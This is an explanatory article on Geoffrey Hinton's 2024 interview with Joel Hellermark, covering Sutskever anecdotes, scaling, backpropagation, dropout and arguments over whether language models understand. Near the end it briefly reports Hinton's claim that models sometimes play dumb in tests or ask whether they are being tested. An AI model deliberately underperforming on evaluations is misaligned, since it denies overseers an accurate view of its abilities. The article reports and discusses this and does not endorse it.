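# Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 interview with Joel Hellermark

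## The interview and Hinton's memories of Ilya Sutskever

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on artificial neural networks, beginning in the 1970s, supplied many of the methods behind today's AI. In April 2024 he spoke for about 45 minutes at the Royal Institution in London with Joel Hellermark, the founder and chief executive of the Swedish company Sana. Hinton was 76 and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He had left Google a year earlier so that he could speak freely about what AI might do to people, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics that October. Hellermark taught himself to program at 13 and started his first company at 16. Sana sells AI software that businesses use to train their staff and to search and ask questions about their own documents.

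Sana showed an edited version of the interview at its summit in Stockholm on 15 May 2024, in a video titled "On working with Ilya, choosing problems, and the power of intuition". The company later reissued the conversation as *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, an episode of its podcast Strange Loop. The episode's machine-made transcript comes with a disclaimer about "amusing errors" and contains many of them, including "Elia" and, once, "LDA" for "Ilya".

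The Ilya in the title is Ilya Sutskever, who studied under Hinton in Toronto and in 2012 helped build the image-recognition network that set off the boom in the field. He then co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and became its chief scientist. On 14 May 2024, one day before the Stockholm showing, he announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Hinton had recorded his memories weeks earlier, so he was not commenting on the departure.

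### Weights, gradients and a tiny network

A neural network is a web of simple units, or neurons, each of which adds up the numbers that reach it and passes on a result. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another, and learning changes the weights. Take about the smallest network that shows the whole procedure, with one input, one neuron in the middle and one output. The input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the middle neuron holds 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 3. Suppose the right answer was 4. If the error is the square of the miss, it is 1. (Real networks also bend each neuron's sum with a non-linear function, which the example leaves out.)

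The gradient gives, for each weight, how much and in which direction a small change would alter that error. Backpropagation computes it by starting at the output and working backwards. A small rise in the output changes the error at a rate of 2 × (3 − 4) = −2. The second weight multiplies a 1, so its entry in the gradient is also −2. For the first weight, backpropagation multiplies the output's −2 by the second weight, giving −2 × 3 = −6, and then by the input, 2, giving −12. This is the chain rule from calculus, which backpropagation applies to millions of weights in one backward sweep. Both entries are negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers the error, and a small change to the first weight has six times the effect. Adding a hundredth of 12 to the first weight and a hundredth of 2 to the second raises the output to 3.74 and reduces the error from 1 to about 0.07.

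A language model is a network that learns in this way to predict the next symbol in a text, which may be a character, a word or part of a word (a "token"). Its output is a probability for every possible symbol. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) explains the error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error is the negative logarithm of that probability. Researchers call the average error over all tokens the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

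### The student at the door

Hinton was programming in his office, probably on a Sunday, when he heard an urgent knock. It was Ilya Sutskever, a young student who had been cooking fries over the summer and would rather be working in the lab. Hinton suggested he make an appointment, and Sutskever asked whether they could talk now. Hinton gave him the 1986 *Nature* article in which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams had presented backpropagation. A week later Sutskever came back and said he hadn't understood it. Hinton was disappointed, since "it's only the chain rule". Sutskever answered that he had understood that part, but didn't see why Hinton didn't give the gradient to "a sensible function optimizer".

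It was a good question, as the tiny network shows. A step of one hundredth of the gradient worked well, but a step of one tenth moves the weights to 1.7 and 3.2, which raises the output to 10.88 and the error from 1 to 47. The gradient gives the slope at one spot, but not how far that slope holds. Numerical analysts had long had methods that also use curvature (how the gradient changes from place to place) to pick a direction and a step length. Sutskever was asking, in effect, why people who trained neural networks didn't use these methods. One obstacle was the size of the table of curvatures, which mathematicians call the Hessian. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network of 4.9 million weights has a table of 24 trillion entries.

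The question, Hinton says, "took us quite a few years to think about". James Martens, another Toronto student, published a practical answer in 2010, called Hessian-free optimization. The method treats the error around the current weights as a smooth bowl and looks for the bottom with a procedure that only needs the table multiplied by one list of numbers at a time, so the table never has to be written out. Each multiplication takes roughly as much computation as a gradient. The method then moves the weights and builds a new bowl. *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization* (Martens and Sutskever, 2011) applied the method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Gradients in such networks tend to shrink or blow up exponentially as they pass back through the steps, and most researchers had given up on training these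 networks. With an added damping scheme, the two students trained recurrent networks on artificial puzzles with delays too long for the standard methods. Their networks also beat the Long Short-Term Memory network, the best earlier design, on three sets of real data.

The answer did not last, though. Later in the interview, Hinton credits the success of today's big models to stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps, each based on a random sample of the data. Developers of large language models do use refinements of this method.

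Sutskever gave his own account of their meeting in the University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, an interview from his time as OpenAI's research director. He doesn't mention the knock on Hinton's door or the fries. In 2003, after his second year of undergraduate mathematics, he asked Diane Horton, the associate chair for undergraduate studies, about research in machine learning, and she sent him to Hinton. Hinton gave him "a few papers to read", and he managed to read them. The two accounts are broadly compatible. Horton's advice would explain why a stranger came to Hinton's door, and Hinton may remember only the paper that led to an argument.

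Sutskever recalls that his first project was to improve Stochastic Neighbor Embedding, a method of Hinton's for drawing maps that place similar things close together, and a paper came out of it some years later. That paper was probably the one behind Hinton's next anecdote, about a project that used several maps of the same words, so that "bank" could lie near "greed" in one map and near "river" in another. *Visualizing Similarity Data with a Mixture of Maps* (Cook, Sutskever and colleagues, 2007) matches this description, except that its example uses "loan" instead of "greed". On a single map, if "bank" is one centimetre from both "river" and "loan", then "river" and "loan" can be at most two centimetres apart, and a reader will take them for related words. The paper therefore treats the similarities as a mixture of several kinds and gives each kind its own flat map. It applies the method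 to a toy example, a database of human word associations, images of handwritten digits and lists of numbers that represent words.

The work was in Matlab, a language for calculating with matrices, and every change meant reorganising the code. Sutskever got fed up and said he would write an interface that let him program in another language and converted the result into Matlab. Hinton told him not to get diverted because it would take a month, but Sutskever replied that he had done it that morning.

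### "A bit of a copout"

Hellermark then turns to scale, meaning how large the model is, how much data it is trained on and how much computation the training uses. Hinton says Sutskever "was always preaching" that a bigger network would work better. Hinton thought this was "a bit of a copout" and that the field would need new ideas too. In 2024 he concedes that his student was "basically right". He says new ideas such as the transformer (the network design behind current language models) helped a lot, but the scale of the data and the computation mattered more. He and his colleagues had expected computers to get perhaps a hundred times faster, but the increase was more like a billion times, and they had looked for clever solutions to problems that bigger machines would have solved anyway.

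Sutskever's account in the University of Toronto's interview is, if anything, bolder than Hinton's. He says he realised before most people that a big, deep network with a lot of data could solve any pattern-recognition problem. But he also expected progress to speed up as "genuinely new ideas" emerged, so he never believed in size alone quite as fully as Hinton suggests.

Scale needs hardware, and Hinton also recalled how his group came to use graphics cards. Around 2006 a former student, the computer-vision researcher Rick Szeliski, pointed out that graphics cards are very good at multiplying matrices and that Hinton's work was basically all matrix multiplication. Passing 300 texts through a layer that links 1,500 neurons to 1,500 others takes 675 million multiplications, and a graphics chip can do many of them at once. Hinton's group bought gaming cards and found that they "made things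 go 30 times faster". The group then bought one of Nvidia's Tesla systems, with four chips, and used it for speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton told a thousand researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference, to buy Nvidia's cards. He wrote to the company to mention this and ask for a free card, but nobody replied. Years later he told the story to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and received a card.

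Hinton's account is the only source for the speed-up and the unanswered mail, but there is some support for the timing. By November 2009, Volodymyr Mnih at Toronto had written up a Python package for matrix arithmetic on Nvidia chips, and the lab used it for the paper Hinton mentions next.

### What the 2011 paper found

That paper is the best early test of the disagreement because both men co-wrote it. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of a text. They stripped the markup from the Wikipedia text, though Hinton remembers predicting its HTML. Each training text was about 100 megabytes and used an alphabet of 86 characters. The network had 4.9 million weights, and training it with Hessian-free optimization took about five days on eight graphics chips. They suggested the network was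 "arguably the deepest and largest neural network ever trained".

The network also had a new design. In an ordinary recurrent network, the incoming character only adds to the memory. Sutskever and his co-authors made the character determine the weights that turn the old memory into the new one. Their example is the ending "-ing". An "i" after a verb stem such as "fix" or "break" makes an "n" likely, but neither the stem nor the "i" is good evidence alone, so adding their separate effects captures the pattern poorly. At this network's size, a full weight matrix for each of the 86 characters would have needed over 190 million weights, so they built each matrix by combining simple matrices from a shared set.

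They measured the result in bits per character, which is the loss calculated with base-2 logarithms. Guessing at random among 86 characters would score 6.4 bits. A score of 1.60 means the model typically gave the right character a probability of about a third. They compared the model with the sequence memoizer, a statistical model that stores the contexts it has seen, and PAQ, a compression program that combines the predictions of many hand-picked models, some of which work with whole words.

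| Text | Sequence memoizer | PAQ | Network, 100 MB of text | Network, about 1 GB of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.66 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| *New York Times* | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| Machine-learning papers | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.31 | – |

So the network beat one rival and lost to the other on all three texts, but it could do things that neither of them could. It closed brackets and quotation marks about 30 characters after opening them. It treated "(ABC et al" as the start of a citation in brackets, although no author of that name appeared in its training text. In another test, the network had to unscramble sets of seven words from *Anna Karenina*, each with 5,040 possible orders. It got 34% of the sentences right, against the memoizer's 27%. The text it generated freely was fluent but made no sense. When asked for the meaning of life, it began with "the tradition of the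 ancient human reproduction". Hinton says they were always amazed at how well it worked and could never quite believe that it understood anything.

The 2011 results leaned toward Hinton's view of scale. Training on ten times the data moved the Wikipedia score from 1.60 to 1.55 and the newspaper score by only 0.01. The new design made a bigger difference than the extra data. On the machine-learning papers, it scored 1.56, while an ordinary recurrent network with slightly more weights scored 1.65.

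Still, the data test enlarged only the training set. With 100 megabytes, the network scored 1.53 on the Wikipedia text it had trained on and 1.60 on text it had not seen. With the larger set, the scores were 1.54 and 1.55. The extra data had closed nearly the whole gap, and the remaining limit was the size of the network, which had 4.9 million weights. Sutskever and his co-authors recognized this and called the network fairly well trained already. In their last lines they imagined one with billions of connections, for which "brute force alone" might be enough to do better. They added that it would take far more computing power, which nobody could give them in 2011. The sentence reads like Sutskever's side of the argument, and Hinton was a co-author of the paper, thirteen years before the interview.

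### Scale since the interview

By November 2025 Sutskever was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and he sounded more like the Hinton of 2003. In *Ilya Sutskever*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, roughly, and that it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He said companies had loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, but the supply of text is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Many people took this to mean that scaling was over. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported his clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

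About three months later the curve bent sharply the other way. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, and the test text was a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the points. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Jared Kaplan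 (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with a loss curve for the models of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, which also falls over time.

Anyone who had written off pretraining in 2025 was wrong. It is harder to say whether Sutskever was wrong, because he had predicted further gains and denied only that they would be enough. A steeper curve also does not show that size caused the improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then got two years' worth of research to work at once, and only then moved on to larger runs. gw does not claim to know this, only that any other explanation has to be better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape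 of the curve reflects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because the sample of unseen code is small.

The long flat stretch before 2026 matters as much as the drop. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Ben Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from the grades. This was a new idea about training that a bigger pretraining run would not have supplied, although labs then scaled it up as well.

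Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms and data cut the computation needed to reach a given ability several-fold every year, but warns that the figure could be off by nearly a factor of ten.

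One small-scale experiment separates the effects of data and model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about three times what the eight chips of 2011 could have managed in five days if each did a trillion operations a second without pause. Much of the gain from data came from choosing and filtering the text, so it can't be credited simply to size. Patel and Han also doubt that efficiency is the right measure of the model ideas, which mainly made it possible to use more computation by stopping gradients from exploding or memory from running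 out. Hessian-free optimization served the same purpose in 2011 for a kind of network that most people had stopped trying to train.

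## Why Hinton says language models understand

Hinton could never quite believe that the 2011 network understood what it wrote, but he doesn't doubt that its successors do. When Hellermark asks how these models learn to predict the next word, and why that is the wrong way to think about them, Hinton replies that he doesn't believe it is wrong. The models do predict the next symbol, and he thinks doing that well requires understanding.

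### From prediction to understanding

When someone asks a language model a question, the next symbol it has to predict is the first word of the answer. Hinton argues that the model has no good way to choose that word unless it has understood the question. Training rewards good predictions, so it pushes the model towards understanding the question or, as Hinton puts it, "you're forcing it to understand".

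Sutskever and colleagues described this idea in 2011. They wrote that a model can make some progress using vocabulary, grammar and shallow associations, such as "milk" often appearing soon after "cow". But they thought that, past a certain point, better prediction must come from "a deeper understanding of the text's meaning". Sutskever later made the same point with a detective story, which Queloz and Beckmann (2026) retell in *Why We Care About Understanding*. To predict the culprit, a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot.

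The detective story also shows how weak the push toward understanding can be. Suppose one model follows the plot and predicts the culprit's name with certainty, while another spreads its prediction evenly over ten suspects. The first model needs 3.3 fewer bits to encode that one word, which averages to 0.00004 bits per word over an 80,000-word book. Training rewards understanding, but learning grammar and stock phrases improves prediction far more, so a model will learn those first, which fits the fluent nonsense of the 2011 network.

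### Colin's aunts

Most people, Hinton says, still picture the old kind of autocomplete, which worked by counting. It estimated the chance of a third word, given the two before it, as

count(w1 w2 w3) / count(w1 w2)

Hinton had built an alternative by 1986, and he thinks it was the first neural language model to use embeddings and backpropagation. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent a symbol, and related symbols get similar lists. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), he invented two families of twelve people, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. Twelve relations, such as father, aunt and nephew, connected the people within each family. Every fact was a triple, such as "Colin, sister, Charlotte", and the network had to supply the last term from the first two.

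If "Colin, sister, Charlotte" appears once in the data, the counting method correctly gives Charlotte a probability of 1/1. But if the data leaves out every fact about Colin's aunts, the formula for predicting them becomes 0/0 and has no answer. The method can't use the fact that Charlotte has the same aunts, because it treats "Colin" and "Charlotte" only as different strings.

In Hinton's network each name switched on one of 24 input units, so at first no two names were more alike than any others. The weights turned the name into six numbers and the relation into six more. Twelve further units combined these, and the result passed through another six units to 24 outputs, one for each person. After training, one of the six units for people mostly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded the person's generation and a third encoded the branch of the family, though neither was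 labelled in the training data. Colin's embedding therefore encodes that he is English and in the youngest generation, and "aunt" means a woman one generation up. Only three of the 24 people fit, and the facts about Charlotte's aunts help to rule out Colin's mother. That leaves the right answers, Margaret and Jennifer.

The two family trees yield 104 questions, counting any question with two right answers once. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, going through the list 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights, and the network got all four right the first time and three the second. Eight test answers are not many, but counting past examples would have got none of them right. In every test the network also leaned slightly towards the matching person in the other family, a sign that it was using one structure for both.

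None of the six units recorded whether the first person was a man or a woman. Hinton explained that each of the twelve relations already fixes the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex didn't help the network predict it. If he had included "spouse", there would have been more pressure to learn the first person's sex. This limits the 2024 argument, because training forces a model to understand only as much as prediction requires.

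In 1986 Hinton was more careful with the word "understand" than he was in the interview. He defined a unit by the set of people for whom it was active, which let him avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understood what "old" meant.

### Three views of language

Hinton now answers the awkward questions with a view of how language relates to thought. On the old symbolic view, thinking means applying rules of inference to strings of symbols in a logical language with no ambiguity (Sana's transcript has "no bigotry"), and a symbol's only property is whether it is identical to another symbol. On the opposite view, everything inside the head is vectors, or long lists of numbers. Translation programs worked like this around 2014. A recurrent network read a sentence and encoded its meaning in one large "thought vector", which the program then used to produce the sentence in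 another language.

Hinton now holds a view between these two, in which the symbols remain but each one has an embedding. Many layers of the network enrich these embeddings, which interact to predict the embedding of the next symbol. He once thought symbol processing was as much nonsense as the religion he encountered at school. He now agrees with Fernando Pereira, a researcher at Google, that people do reason with symbols, and that those symbols are natural language.

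In a footnote to the 1986 paper, Hinton wrote that a network cannot work out the meaning of an ambiguous word like "bank" separately from the rest of the phrase. His simulation did not use context in this way. Today's transformers do, through a mechanism called attention, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. "Bank" starts with a general-purpose embedding. Attention then brings in information from earlier words, and "water", "mud" or "fish" will shift the embedding towards the "riverbank" meaning.

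Hinton bases his definition of understanding on this view. He says that, in brains as in language models, understanding is knowing how to turn symbols into such vectors and how the elements of the vectors should interact to predict the next symbol. The definition does not mention experience or contact with the world. By this definition, the 1986 network understood a little about families, and any model that predicts well through embeddings understands what it reads. The claim about machines follows easily from this definition, so the claim about brains is the one that needs defending. A critic who thinks people understand in some further way can accept Hinton's whole account of the machine and still reject his conclusion.

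### The compost heap and the atom bomb

Hinton says most people can't explain why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could. It answered that the energies and timescales are very different, but that a hotter heap produces heat faster, just as more neutrons in a bomb produce more neutrons faster. Hinton believes the model has understood that both are chain reactions and uses this to compress what it knows, since a structure shared by two topics needs to be stored only once. He expects there are hundreds of such analogies that people haven't noticed.

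GPT-4's answer is good because it picks out a relation between quantities rather than the usual associations with either topic, and separates that relation from the differences in scale. But one prompt can't show whether GPT-4 worked out the analogy or reproduced it from its training text. Gardeners already talk of the "critical mass" a heap needs to heat up, so the comparison may well have been in print. OpenAI has not released the training text, so outsiders can't check.

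*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that tests of whether models can track other people's beliefs faced the same difficulty. GPT-4 matched or beat people on published tests, which its training data probably included, but scored about ten percentage points lower than people on newly written ones. The psychologist Tomer Ullman took a classic puzzle, in which a bag labelled "chocolate" holds popcorn, and made the bag transparent. The older GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the label would fool someone. These models are long out of date, but the same method could be applied to the compost heap example. One could ask a model about pairs of things that nobody has compared, or about an imaginary heap that makes less heat as it warms, and check whether the answer changes as it should.

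Compression is also weaker evidence than Hinton suggests. Queloz and Beckmann compare the astronomer Johannes Kepler with a stenographer. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by writing it in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about the planets. They argue that a model of how things are related makes compression possible, but that compression doesn't prove such a model exists.

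### Can text alone carry meaning?

Hinton's definition leaves out any connection to the world, which many critics think meaning depends on. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic cases. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but produces fluent Chinese answers by following a rule book. Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described an octopus that taps a cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it fails because it has never encountered anything the words refer to.

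The 1986 family trees make this objection precise. The English and Italian trees have the same shape, so you can replace every English name with its Italian counterpart and all the relations remain true. Someone who knew only the triples could answer any question about how Colin is related to the others and still be unable to pick him out in a room.

Several philosophers and scientists reply that meaning requires less than this. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived a prime number or a quark, and text is full of the relations that give such words their meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without contact with it because they belong to a community that uses the name. They suggest that models may be able to refer to things in the same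 way.

Ordinary text also has much less symmetry than two identical trees. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained only on text arrange colour words much as human perception arranges colours. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a text grid. The model extended them correctly to other directions, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled the words. So relations in text can match the layout of things outside it, which the octopus story gives no reason to expect.

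Many current models also take in images, and some can take actions. A model that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues note that most of this feedback arrives as text, and they know of no test of whether it changes the model's internal representations. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language researchers who responded said that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

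### Looking inside

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that converses by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. It would behave as if it understood, without understanding anything. No language model could produce all its replies this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens, and even the sensible ones must far outnumber any model's weights. But a model could still combine some lookup with many shallow tricks. Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish competence, which concerns behaviour, from understanding, which depends on how the mind behind the behaviour is organised. Finding out how a model is organised requires examining its internal workings.

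Beckmann and Queloz sort what researchers have found inside language models by three kinds of understanding. The first, conceptual understanding, means connecting the many appearances of one thing. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. This is the best support for Hinton's own definition of understanding, since it shows an embedding helping to produce the model's talk of the bridge, not just accompanying it.

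The next kind of understanding is knowing facts about the world, and the last is grasping a principle that ties many facts together. The evidence that networks can grasp principles includes grokking, in which a small network first memorises its examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. A researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. The network's internal complexity usually falls when this happens, as if one rule had replaced a long list.

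Other findings are relevant to whether a model has an internal picture of its situation and uses it to look ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The model activated candidate rhyme words before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed one of those words or inserted another, the line changed. A model that predicts one symbol at a time can evidently still plan several words ahead.

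Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a perfect world model can fall short of human understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. A model could track every domino and predict which ones will stay up without representing the reason one particular domino never falls, which is that 641 is prime. One could add that fact to the world model, but they object that if any abstract idea can count as part of a world model, the theory that understanding consists of having one can no longer be wrong. They criticize only this definition of understanding and leave open whether machines understand in some other way.

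If understanding means competence that holds up in unfamiliar cases, the evidence that language models understand is mixed. Mancoridis and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could correctly define a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, and then make mistakes in applying it that no person who knew the definition would make, which they called Potemkin understanding. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher in 51% of cases when the solution was a likely sentence, but in only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason before answering do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

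In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported the finding that bears most directly on Hinton's argument. They identified a small part of the activity inside large models, the J-space, that holds only a few dozen concepts at once. When they disabled it, the models still parsed, classified and continued text fluently, but they got worse at flexible inference. Models can evidently do much of next-word prediction without the machinery for such inference. This doesn't refute Hinton, since the models did acquire that machinery, but it does mean that fluent text is poor evidence of it and that tests for it have to be hard.

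### Chomsky and the child

Hinton also thinks the success of these models settles an old dispute in linguistics. He says statisticians, linguists and most AI researchers believed for years that a big random network could never learn anything really complicated without innate knowledge. He attributes to Noam Chomsky the idea that children cannot learn language unless it is "all kind of [wired] in already and just matures", and calls this "clearly nonsense". He accepts that the brain has plenty of innate structure but says it doesn't need any for things that are easily learned.

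The usual reply is that children learn from far less text. A child who heard 30,000 words a day would hear about 110 million in ten years, whereas large models train on trillions, more than ten thousand times as many. Hinton's evidence refutes the claim that nothing could learn grammar from data alone, but not the narrower claim that a child, with so little data, needs some innate help. The network of 2011 trained on 100 megabytes of text, roughly what the same child would hear in a year and a half. It learned to spell but not to make sense, which proves little because the network was also tiny.

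Hinton begins to answer this elsewhere in the interview, where he says that a model that can see and pick things up needs less language. Children can do both. But the phrase "clearly nonsense" would be fair only after someone had trained such a model on about as many words as a child gets.

### Feelings, a robot and consciousness

Hellermark then asks about consciousness, and about an assistant that remembers a lifetime of conversations and learns that its user has died. Hinton says such systems "can have feelings too". He says people have an "inner theater" model of perception and a similar model of feelings, as things that only the person who has them can experience, and he calls the model of feelings "equally wrong". The published version contains no earlier discussion of perception or an inner theater, so the passage he refers back to must have been edited out.

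Hinton instead defines feelings as actions we would perform if it weren't for constraints. When he says he feels like punching "Gary" on the nose, he means that he would do it if his frontal lobes didn't inhibit him. The definition easily fits a chatbot. Researchers have found a pattern inside language models that makes them refuse requests, and a model that would write an insult if this pattern were turned off has a feeling in Hinton's sense. But the definition is too broad, because it also applies to a heating system that would warm a room if its valve weren't jammed.

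He adds that he saw a robot have an emotion in Edinburgh in 1973. It had two grippers and could assemble a toy car from separate pieces, but its vision wasn't good enough to handle them in a pile. So it whacked the pile and scattered the pieces. Hinton says that if a person did this, we would say they were cross with the situation.

The robot was Freddy, and the people who worked with it remember a routine. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Robot memories*, Freddy looked for parts it could recognise and, if it found none, pushed its hands through the pile to break it up a bit and looked again. The pile was expected, since the university's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* describes the task as building a toy car and a boat from a heap of mixed parts tipped onto a table. Hinton had also just defined a feeling as an action that something holds back, so the example doesn't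 fit his definition either, because nothing stopped Freddy from acting.

By June 2026, Hinton had gone further, saying "I believe they're already conscious" in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. He argued that models sometimes play dumb in tests or ask whether someone is testing them. Researchers then write that the model was "aware" of the test, and Hinton says that in ordinary speech "aware" means conscious.

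This step doesn't follow, because of a distinction Block drew in 1995. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it to reason, report and act, while a system is phenomenally conscious if its existence feels like something from the inside. A model that notices it is being tested shows access consciousness, and the J-space may be part of how models achieve this, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have any experience. Hinton would presumably reply that this "inside" is the inner theatre again, but the published interview doesn't include his argument for that.

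## How Hinton chooses problems and uses intuition

When Hellermark asks how he selects the right problems, Hinton first points out that he did the work with his students. He warns that scientists' theories about how they work probably don't have much to do with the truth, then offers his own. He says he looks for something that everybody agrees on but that "feels wrong" to him. He tries to work out why, and if he can, he writes a small computer program that shows the accepted view failing.

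In June 2024, he gave the University of Edinburgh an example of a belief that had counted against neural networks for years. Critics assumed that a network would get trapped in a local optimum, where any small change to its weights makes it worse even though much better sets of weights exist. He says this sounded so plausible that nobody tested it. Critics could have checked how a trained network's error curved in every direction.

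Hinton also likes to solve a problem before he reads what others have written about it. His doctoral supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, used to say that "reading rots the mind". This habit can lead Hinton to repeat existing work. His first paper was going to extend a proof about simple networks to neurons with more than two states, but when he looked for works to cite, he found the proof in a textbook.

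### Silencing half the neurons

Hinton gives Hellermark the example of dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons at each training step. He says most people expect this to make a network worse, and in the short term it does, but in the end the network generalises better. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) tested dropout on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each time the network saw a training image, every neuron between the input and the output had a 50% chance of being switched off. The best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors on the test images. Dropout, together with a cap on the size of each neuron's incoming weights, reduced this to about 130. Also blanking out a random fifth of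 the pixels reduced it to about 110.

To see why this helps, suppose the right output is 1, and one neuron contributes 10 while another contributes −9. The pair gives the right answer on the training images, but if a new image makes the first neuron respond 10% more strongly, the output doubles to 2. Dropout often silences one of the two, leaving an output of 10 or −9. The error is then large, and the gradient pushes both neurons towards smaller contributions that are useful on their own. Training goes worse at first because such pairs fit the training data quickly, and dropout keeps breaking them up. Hinton and his co-authors also found that first-layer neurons trained with dropout responded to shapes like pen strokes, while those in an ordinary network were hard to interpret.

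Dropout also averages many networks with little computation. One of the networks in the paper had two layers of 800 neurons, which contain 2¹⁶⁰⁰ smaller networks. Training ran through the 60,000 images 3,000 times, so nearly all of the 180 million presentations trained a different small network. These networks all shared their weights. For the test, the researchers turned every neuron on and halved its outgoing weights, because twice as many neurons were now active. The result is close to an average of all the small networks' predictions.

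Hinton overstates how settled the opposing view was. Statisticians had been averaging models trained on random selections of the data since the 1990s, and the 2012 paper describes dropout as an extreme form of that method. Dropout is mainly useful when there is too little data. Developers of large language models often leave it out of pretraining because a model that is trained on most of its text only once has little chance to memorise it.

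### Learning from a bad teacher

Hellermark asks whether language models need something like self-play to go beyond what people know. Hinton says this may well be a missing component, but he doesn't think it is "entirely necessary", because a network can already do better than its training data. In his other demonstration, he trained a network on handwritten digits with half the labels wrong, and it got down to "5% error or less".

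The published result is better than the one Hinton remembers. In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan, Hinton and colleagues corrupted the labels once, before training. Each mislabeled image therefore kept the same wrong label throughout training, so the network couldn't average out the error.

| Wrong training labels | Chance of the right label | Chance of each wrong label | Error on test images |
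|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.01% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.056 | 2.29% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.089 | 8.23% |

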